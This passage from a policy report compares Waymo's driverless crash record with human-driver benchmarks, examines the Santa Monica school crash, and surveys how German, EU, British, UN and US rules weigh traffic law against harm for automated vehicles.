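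The attentive driver would therefore have avoided 30 of the 39 crashes, compared with 32 for the software. But Scanlon and colleagues gave the modelled driver the software's speed and position before each conflict, so both totals include the 20 crashes that the software avoided by ordinary driving. The software's quicker or better emergency response prevented only two further crashes. Its behaviour before the emergency mattered much more, and a person could in principle drive the same way.

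These results come from a company testing its own product, in simulations that were easier than real driving. The researchers worked from police reports, which seldom recorded the surrounding traffic, so the simulated vehicle usually had no other cars blocking its view or its escape route. The simulated sensors performed at their average level. The simulations also excluded crashes that a software fault might cause, and such crashes would not appear in a record of human crashes.

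### The record to mid-2026

Driverless vehicles have now driven far enough to be compared with human drivers on real crashes. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its vehicles were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. They were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where average human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%.

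The company counts every crash in which its vehicle makes contact, regardless of fault. The table gives its figures for the main types of injury crash.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
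| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all did much better than the benchmark here, so Koopman's warning that one group's risk can be higher even when the total is lower does not apply to them.

IIHS has checked the overall result independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) combined state police records and regional mileage with the crash reports that operators must file under federal rules. They found that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The study covered nearly 50 million miles up to the end of 2024.

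The results varied by city. Carrier Management (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% less common overall, which is very close to Waymo's own figure for a longer period.

### How the human benchmark works

These comparisons use different kinds of records for robotaxis and human drivers. Robotaxi operators must report almost any contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers often report nothing, and IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of injuries never reach the police, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. IIHS therefore counted only the robotaxi crashes that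 a person would typically report.

Waymo addresses this problem by focusing on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. It calculates human crash rates from police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its vehicles drive most. It then raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

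Empty vehicles also complicate the comparison, because a robotaxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed 2,450 incidents from all the operators that file federal reports, and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. About half of the driverless vehicles that crashed were unoccupied. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. The figure for occupied driverless vehicles was 44%, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap.

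By a rough calculation, if Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion (28 to 44), it would be about 1.04 per million miles, or 72% below the benchmark. If the benchmark also left out the allowance for unreported human crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 59% lower. Both adjustments are deliberately unfavourable to Waymo.

Other limitations are harder to put a number on:

- Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.
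- Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police records would not count the vehicle either. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison misses the crash.
- Operators write the federal crash reports themselves. In a sample where the recorded points of contact made the automated vehicle the striking party in 26 crashes, a language model that read the operators' descriptions agreed in only 7.
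- A tow is a poor sign of a severe crash, because operators collect vehicles that cannot resume driving even when the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

The results also cover only one company's vehicles, on city streets it has mapped in advance. Jang cites an earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that found automated vehicles more prone to accidents than human-driven ones at dawn, at dusk and when turning. But that study mixed driverless vehicles with ordinary cars that had driver assistance.

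Some critics accept the figures but reject the comparison with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, asleep or texting. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Supporters of Vision Zero would agree, since they consider even three crashes with a serious injury or a death unacceptable. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

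*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general, and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars, which often have automatic braking and similar aids.

### Crashes that other drivers start

Neither Waymo's totals nor the IIHS rates divide crashes by legal fault, but the crash types allow an estimate. In a typical collision between two vehicles at a junction, one driver starts the conflict and the other responds. The benchmark counts both vehicles, so the human driver would have been the responder in about half of the 404 expected crashes, or 202. A vehicle that never started a conflict but responded no better than an average driver would therefore have had about 202 injury crashes at junctions.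 Waymo's vehicles had 15, which is about 93% fewer even if other people started all of them.

Lawful driving in the narrow sense cannot explain a reduction that large, unless the benchmark is badly wrong. The vehicles must also have avoided most of the injury crashes that other drivers would have caused. Keeping to the speed limit probably helped, because it gives a driver who misjudges a left turn more time to clear the junction. Waymo's routes may also have helped, if its vehicles used fewer difficult junctions than human drivers in the same district.

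Rear-end crashes make up about one in six of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but just over half of Waymo's. In Jang's data, driverless vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead only about once for every eight times that someone ran into them, whereas human drivers as a group, by definition, hit and are hit equally often. If the same ratio applies to Waymo's 88 rear-end injury crashes, other drivers hit its vehicles from behind in about 78 of them. The benchmark would predict about 85, so the vehicles would have prevented very few.

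IIHS found a larger effect when it included crashes without injuries. Waymo's vehicles rear-ended others 91% less often than human-driven vehicles did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The remaining rates, 9% and 60% of the human ones, are in a ratio of about one to seven, which is close to Jang's. The 40% reduction suggests that a vehicle has some influence over the driver behind it, perhaps by braking early and gently. It is also a marked change from Goodall's 2021 finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind.

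Both the simulations and the road data show that a vehicle can do a lot to prevent crashes with drivers who turn across its path or pedestrians who step out, because it can see them and slow down. Whichever of the three goals its developers chose, it can do almost nothing to prevent a crash when a driver behind it fails to stop at a red light.

### The child in Santa Monica

The January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, described earlier, shows how much the outcome can depend on the vehicle's speed before a pedestrian appears. The Waymo vehicle had just dropped off a passenger in front of the elementary school and turned into the next street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the girl got out of the last car and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The vehicle braked from 17 mph, but the area near its right headlight hit her.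 She fell, then walked to the kerb.

Waymo says that its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge. It also says that the vehicle hit her at under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The second figure comes from Waymo's model of attentive driving. If Waymo used the model as it did for the Chandler crashes, the modelled driver also approached at 17 mph, so the comparison cannot show whether a careful person would have driven at that speed.

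Waymo's own figures suggest that a slightly lower speed would have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds depends only on how hard the vehicle brakes and over what distance. Here it is at least:

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

The square root of 253 is about 15.9. A vehicle that braked equally hard over the same distance would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed up to about 15.9 mph. From 15 mph it would have stopped with a little room to spare. (The speeds are approximate, and she might still have run into the stopped vehicle.)

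The speed limit was 25 mph at the point of impact but 15 mph until about 40 feet before it. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the vehicle was probably exceeding the lower limit moments before the crash, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not give its speed in the 15 mph zone. The vehicle may have obeyed both limits. If it left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph and accelerated at 1.5 m/s², it would have reached 17 mph in about 14 feet, leaving just enough room to react and brake within the 40 feet.

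NHTSA is examining what the vehicle did after the impact and how Waymo intends its vehicles to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they keep to posted limits. It noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Those signs of danger resemble the group of children that led the court in *Paramasivan v Wicks* to expect a driver to slow to 15 mph. Under the broad reading of legal compliance, 17 mph may therefore have been too fast even where the limit was 25 mph.

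In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced its Reference Driver, a model developed with researchers at TU Delft that can simulate how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. The model could address the approach speed as well as the reaction. The announcement gives no new estimate for Santa Monica. Both federal investigations were still open at that time, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026).

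### What the crash data show about the three goals

No company has run otherwise identical vehicles under each of the three goals, so nobody can attribute Waymo's results to any one goal. Waymo's vehicles differ from human drivers in many ways at once. They are never drunk, their sensors cover every direction, they usually keep to the speed limit, and they slow down for hazards that many people would ignore.

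The evidence is strongest against the narrow reading of legal compliance, in which a vehicle only has to obey the traffic code. Obeying the code prevents most of the crashes that a vehicle would start, but the junction figures suggest that a vehicle can also prevent most of the injury crashes that others would start there. A developer who aimed only to obey the code would give up that benefit. The broad reading requires at least some of the caution needed to prevent these crashes, because it includes a duty of care that extends to people who break the rules.

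Anticipation also appears to prevent more crashes than emergency manoeuvres do, which favours maximal safety. In the Chandler simulations, the software avoided 32 responder crashes, 20 of them through ordinary driving alone. But the crash rates do not measure the drawbacks of caution, such as longer trips or delays to other traffic. They also do not show whether an even more cautious vehicle would prevent more crashes, or how many passengers would switch to human-driven cars.

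The data provide the least evidence about harm minimisation, because it differs from the other goals mainly when protecting one person endangers another. The reconstructions contained few bystanders, so the simulated vehicle rarely had to choose between people. The published crash totals do not show which options a vehicle rejected. A fleet that sometimes swerved towards a third party to reduce total harm could have almost the same injury rate as one that never did.

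A low crash rate is also poor evidence that a vehicle obeys the law. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on November 9, 2026, over school-bus safety violations. A vehicle that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not raise the injury rate, but it has broken a rule meant to protect children.

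A direct experiment would randomly assign vehicles to different settings on the same streets. Its feasibility depends on how much crash rates differ between the settings. From a baseline of Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, detecting a halving of the rate would take about 70 million miles under each setting, with the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 2.2 billion miles under each, roughly eight times the distance Waymo's whole fleet had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

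## What laws and regulators require

Legislators and regulators set conditions that a driverless vehicle must meet, so developers are not free to choose among the three goals. Most legal systems require a vehicle to obey traffic law, reduce harm and avoid collisions. They differ mainly in what should happen when it cannot do all three at once.

### Germany

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. Under Rule 2, authorities should license automated systems only if the systems are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Rule 5 calls for vehicles that prevent critical situations from arising, a goal similar to maximal safety. Under Rule 7, developers should accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.

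For unavoidable crashes, Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, as well as offsetting victims against one another. But it also says that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". These provisions seem to conflict when a vehicle must hit either one person or five. Steering towards the one reduces the number of injuries, but it also offsets that person against the others. The commission acknowledged that its members had not fully agreed about such dilemmas.

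The last part of Rule 9 forbids people who take part in creating the risks of mobility from sacrificing those who are not involved. Hübner and White make a similar proposal, but neither it nor Rule 9 settles whether the driver of an oncoming car counts as involved.

The ban on offsetting victims reflects German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects, even if they were likely to die anyway. A law requiring vehicles to redirect danger towards the smaller group might face the same objection. The comparison is imperfect because a swerve usually exposes someone to a small risk rather than certain death.

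Parliament turned some of these ideas into binding law in 2021. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move driverless vehicles from testing into regular service. A research paper from the Bundestag (2026) describes Germany as an international pioneer in this field.

The new section 1e of the Road Traffic Act lists what the vehicle's equipment must be able to do. The vehicle must comply on its own with the traffic rules that apply to drivers. It also needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

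- The system's purpose is to avoid and reduce harm.
- If some harm is unavoidable, the system considers the importance of what is at stake, with human life as the highest priority.
- If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system does not weight them by personal characteristics.

Section 1e leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting victims and its protection for people who are not involved. Its wording does not forbid a planner from considering how many people are at risk. Breaking a traffic rule is arguably an action rather than a personal characteristic, so the wording may even permit a planner to give less weight to a lawbreaker's safety. German courts would still have to interpret the section in line with the constitution.

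Under a separate rule in the section, a vehicle that could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a person who oversees it remotely, and sends the data needed to judge the situation. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre if it does not endanger road safety. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would put people in danger, the vehicle must stop safely instead of carrying it out.

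In the earlier example of the parked van, a planner with soft constraints crosses the solid line on its own. Under section 1e, the car stops, proposes to cross and waits for an answer. This takes longer, but a person decides whether to depart from the rule and can be held accountable for that decision.

A supervisor cannot help when a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, because a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about a second. The stopping rule concerns continuing a journey, so it probably does not forbid an emergency swerve into an empty lane. Germany also has a necessity rule for minor offences, which justifies a breach if the breach protects an interest that substantially outweighs the one it harms.

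German law comes close to requiring maximal safety in two places. The Road Traffic Act defines the minimal risk condition as one that ensures the "greatest possible safety" for occupants, other road users and third parties, with due regard to the traffic situation. The traffic code requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children, older people and people who need help, so as not to endanger them at all. An automated vehicle that obeys the code has to do the same once it detects such a person.

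### The European Union

In the European Union, authorities approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission has since amended, sets the approval conditions for automated driving systems. The original text requires the system to "comply with traffic rules of the country of operation" and to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life".

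The performance requirements contain no general permission to break a traffic rule for safety. An exception therefore has to come from national law, such as the German necessity rule or Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act. A vehicle that crosses a border may have to apply different exceptions on each side.

In an emergency, the system must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and reduce the risk to its occupants and everyone else. Like Germany, the European Commission bars the system from giving people different weight based on personal characteristics. It also bars the system from putting the lives of people inside the vehicle above the lives of those outside. This rules out a car that always protects its passengers first, but it does not require the car to put most of the risk on them, as Kauppinen would.

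The ban on using personal characteristics can conflict with the next requirement, that the system should take road users' vulnerability into account. A cyclist is more vulnerable than a car passenger because they have no car around them, but an 80-year-old pedestrian is more vulnerable than a 30-year-old one because of age, which is a personal characteristic. Developers can probably satisfy both requirements by considering only the type of road user, as in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner.

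The regulation also requires vehicles to anticipate danger from pedestrians and cyclists, including those hidden from view. This supports slowing down beside parked cars, though the regulation does not specify by how much. It also requires vehicles to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic.

The overall risk must be no higher than that of comparable human-driven transport. A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. That is a tenth of the rate for human drivers implied by Mobileye's RSS paper, but 100 times the rate the paper proposed as a target. At an average speed of 30 km/h, this is one death per 300 million km.

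One provision could cause harm if developers applied it mechanically. After a crash, the vehicle must aim to stop and then carry out a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco did roughly this when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. A better interpretation is that a vehicle that has stopped may already be in its minimal risk condition. The regulation supports this, since it bars the vehicle from resuming normal operation until self-checks or an operator confirm that it is safe.

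### Britain

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". Neither requirement is absolute, because a vehicle travels safely if it does so "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

A vehicle that crosses a solid line only to avoid hitting people could therefore pass the legal half of the test, because such emergencies are rare and add little to its risk of committing an infraction. Routinely exceeding the speed limit would raise that risk a lot. The Act does not state whether safety or legality takes priority if a vehicle can be safe only by breaking a rule.

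The Act's wording is stricter once a vehicle has authorisation. The Secretary of State may change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single traffic infraction, but does not have to. This discretion is necessary because automatic suspension would take every company off the road within a week. If 1,000 vehicles each drove 200 km a day and committed one infraction every 50,000 km, the fleet would commit four infractions a day.

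The meaning of "acceptably safe" will depend largely on a Statement of Safety Principles. The Act requires these principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety in Britain overall. British law already defines careless driving by comparison with such a driver, so the safety benchmark is itself a legal standard, close to the duty of care.

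The draft statement, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), contains ten principles. The ones most relevant to the three goals are:

- Vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code (Principle 1).
- They should predict hazards and act in time to avoid or minimise harm (Principle 3).
- They should behave in ways that other road users understand (Principle 5).
- They should reduce risk to occupants and others without disproportionately increasing it for any group (Principle 6).

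Principle 1 goes further than the law, because much of the Highway Code is advice, such as its warning against mounting the kerb to make way for an ambulance. Under Principle 8, however, vehicles should interact safely with the emergency services. The draft does not rank the ten principles, so whoever applies them has to decide how to resolve this conflict.

Principle 6 incorporates much of Koopman and Widen's objection to judging vehicles by total harm. Their hypothetical system that doubled pedestrian deaths would not satisfy Principle 6.

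In the draft, the Department for Transport also rejects maximal safety in its literal form, because it considers it unrealistic to expect no collisions. It proposes the standard of a careful and competent driver. It decided against a higher standard because it found no measurable way to define one and feared that a higher standard would delay the safety benefits of automation. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that very cautious vehicles could provoke people to drive aggressively. Others thought the proposed standard was unambitious for machines that do not get tired.

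Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against one because British fleets will be too small at first to produce statistically meaningful results. It would instead assess whether a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, for example by anticipating hazards. An assessor can test this before the vehicle has been in a collision, but two assessors may disagree about how slowly a careful driver would pass a school.

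Under Principle 10, if a developer trains a vehicle on recorded human driving, or otherwise relies on data from human drivers or a comparison with them, those drivers should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A company could not then defend a speeding vehicle on the grounds that most people speed.

None of this is in force yet. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement, and the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until the statement takes effect. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) reports that the government expects to complete the full framework by late 2027.

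### The United Nations

The global rules that a UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 consist of two instruments, because countries approve vehicles in different ways. One is a UN Regulation, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), the Regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it could enter into force at the end of January 2027.

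The other instrument is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country decides through its own process how much of the regulation to adopt, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the text into binding regulations.

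Both instruments use the same basic standard as Britain. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show their system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They must do this in a safety case, which an authority or assessor reviews. The system must also comply with traffic laws and avoid collisions with relevant objects.

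The draft quoted by Sidley states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", which is an absolute ban on starting crashes, much like the aim of RSS. It also requires the system to aim to reduce the severity of a collision that is unavoidable. This second requirement, which covers crashes someone else has started, is weaker because it requires only an attempt.

Much then depends on what "cause" means. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises an SAE proposal that would require manufacturers to analyse the root cause of any collision during testing (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If the system played a part, the manufacturer would have to show that it had dealt with the problem before the vehicle could be approved. A vehicle that passed parked cars too fast could have played a part in a collision even if the pedestrian stepped out illegally, so the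 analysis need not stop at who broke the law.

The rules also forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, which limits how far a developer can pursue maximal safety. British officials proposed guidance clarifying that normal interactions, such as joining a road from a slip road or slowing for traffic lights, do not count as unreasonable disruption even if others have to adjust their speed. It would be harder to defend a robotaxi that stopped for every pedestrian on the pavement.

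Traffic law remains national under both instruments. Whether a vehicle complies when it crosses a solid line to avoid a pedestrian will depend on the exceptions in the country where it is driving. The manufacturer would also have to show in its safety case that a vehicle designed to do this does not create an unreasonable risk. Because the requirements are general and contain few numbers, Sidley expects countries to have some flexibility in applying them.

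### The United States

In the United States, driving software falls under both federal regulation of how companies build vehicles and state regulation of how people drive them.

State laws mostly begin with legal compliance. Arizona requires a company to certify that its driverless vehicles can comply with all applicable traffic laws, and the authorities can cite the company if a vehicle breaks one. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of an automated driving system its operator for the purposes of traffic law. These provisions establish who is responsible for an offence, but not what a planner should do when obeying a rule would be dangerous. A company has to rely on the necessity defence and similar doctrines in such cases.

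California's 2018 regulations for driverless vehicles required manufacturers to certify that their technology was designed to follow the state's Vehicle Code "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the occupants "and/or" other road users. This exception was broader than the necessity defence, since it mentioned neither an imminent danger nor a comparison of harms. Read literally, "and/or" would even cover a breach that made the occupants safer and someone else less safe. But the clause concerned vehicle design and gave nobody immunity from a traffic offence.

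Traffic law has been awkward to enforce against cars with no driver. Parking tickets go to a vehicle's owner, so San Francisco could fine Waymo thousands of times, but tickets for moving offences go to the driver. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in 2025, they had nobody to ticket and could only contact the company.

Since July 2026, a Californian law known as AB 1777 has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law, whether or not anyone was in danger. The notice carries no fine of its own, so the company cannot settle it by paying, but it gives the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a record of each company's alleged violations. A harm-minimising planner that broke traffic rules to reduce harm would accumulate these notices.

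The California DMV can also act when vehicles are dangerous. In October 2023, it suspended Cruise's permits after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. It found that Cruise's vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, can order or oversee a recall when a vehicle fails a federal standard or has a safety-related defect. The governing statute defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and a traffic offence is not in itself grounds for a recall. NHTSA's standards must also be objective, which makes it hard to write one that requires a vehicle to drive like a careful person.

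Congress could change this division of powers. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which, according to Sidley, would expand NHTSA's authority and aim to replace the states' differing rules with a clearer federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. A notice summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists possible chapters on emergency responders, work zones and how to follow the laws of several jurisdictions. The comment period runs until July 2027, so final guidance is unlikely before then.

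### Recalls and orders

NHTSA often treats illegal driving as a source of danger, although illegality is not itself a ground for a federal recall. Tesla went ahead with its rolling-stop recall even though it knew of no crashes. When Tesla recalled its Full Self-Driving Beta system again in 2023, the recall notice described driving through junctions "in an unlawful or unpredictable manner" as increasing the risk of a crash.

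A vehicle can also need a recall without breaking a traffic rule. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 robotaxis because their software could make them pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still. The law usually requires drivers to pull over after a crash, but in these cases doing so could be dangerous.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because their software could let them pass a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. Every state prohibits this, whether or not a child is crossing, because a driver often cannot see a child in front of the bus. By then, Austin's school district had recorded about 20 such incidents that school year. The recall classed the problem as a safety defect that increased the risk of a crash, although the evidence consisted mainly of traffic violations. In November 2026 NHTSA opened the recall query mentioned earlier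 to examine whether this recall had solved the problem.

Three more recalls followed in 2026, one in June over construction zones and two in late November over closed lanes and police hand signals. No federal standard covers how a vehicle should drive through roadworks or respond to a police officer, so each recall had to be based on a safety defect, which meant formally treating the failing as a danger.

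The same behaviour would usually be illegal too. Suppose a vehicle enters closed lanes 100 times, and workers are present five of those times. A police officer could count 100 violations, while an engineer estimating harm would focus on the five. A recall does not require choosing between these counts, because a vehicle that cannot recognise a closed lane will eventually enter one with people in it.

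Even complying with the traffic code alone requires an automated vehicle to understand police hand signals, because traffic codes generally put an officer's directions above signs and signals, as the Dutch rules do. If an officer waves traffic through a red light, a vehicle that waits for green is disobeying the officer and may be blocking an ambulance. The draft guidance to the UN rules expects systems to have a strategy for instructions from road-safety officers, such as giving way or avoiding a road.

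California went further in November 2026 and ordered Waymo off its freeways. A recall normally changes the software and leaves the vehicles on the road, whereas this order limits where they may drive. It therefore doesn't depend on anyone deciding how the planner should weigh law against safety on a freeway. But trips that would have used a freeway now take longer or move to city streets, where there are more pedestrians.

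### Who decides when the requirements conflict

The table compares how the systems treat law and harm, and who resolves a conflict between them.

| System | Traffic law | Harm and safety | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Comply, and stop if continuing would require a breach | Avoid and reduce harm, with human life first | A human supervisor, if there is time |
| European Union | Comply with national rules | Human life first; no more risk than comparable human-driven transport | The manufacturer, then the approval authority |
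| Britain (not yet in force) | Keep the risk of an infraction acceptably low | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | The Secretary of State, before and after authorisation |
| United Nations (regulation pending) | Comply with national rules | Do not cause collisions; reduce the severity of unavoidable ones | The manufacturer, then the authority or assessor |
| California | Comply, with an exception for safety in the 2018 regulations | Vehicles must be safe for the public | The manufacturer, then the DMV |
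| US federal law | No direct role | No unreasonable risk of accidents | The manufacturer, then NHTSA |

Germany most clearly treats the law as a limit, since a vehicle may not decide for itself to break a rule to get past an obstruction. Britain treats compliance partly as a matter of degree, considering how often a vehicle is likely to commit an infraction. US federal law uses harm as the standard, and a broken traffic rule matters as evidence of risk.

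The differences are smaller in an emergency. In the scene with the parked cars, swerving lowers the expected deaths but endangers an oncoming driver. Putting human life first does not settle whether to swerve, because lives are at risk either way. The bans on using personal characteristics do not settle it either, since the planner can calculate expected deaths without using anyone's age or gender. The UN requirement not to cause a collision counts against swerving, because the vehicle would have caused the head-on crash. A British regulator would probably ask whether a careful and competent driver would have swerved, and an American jury might ask something similar.

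None of these systems requires the vehicle to choose the option with the lower total harm. Manufacturers have to settle that question when they write the software, and regulators or courts will usually consider it only after someone has been hurt. The main exception is the German supervisor procedure, which works only when the vehicle can safely stop and wait.
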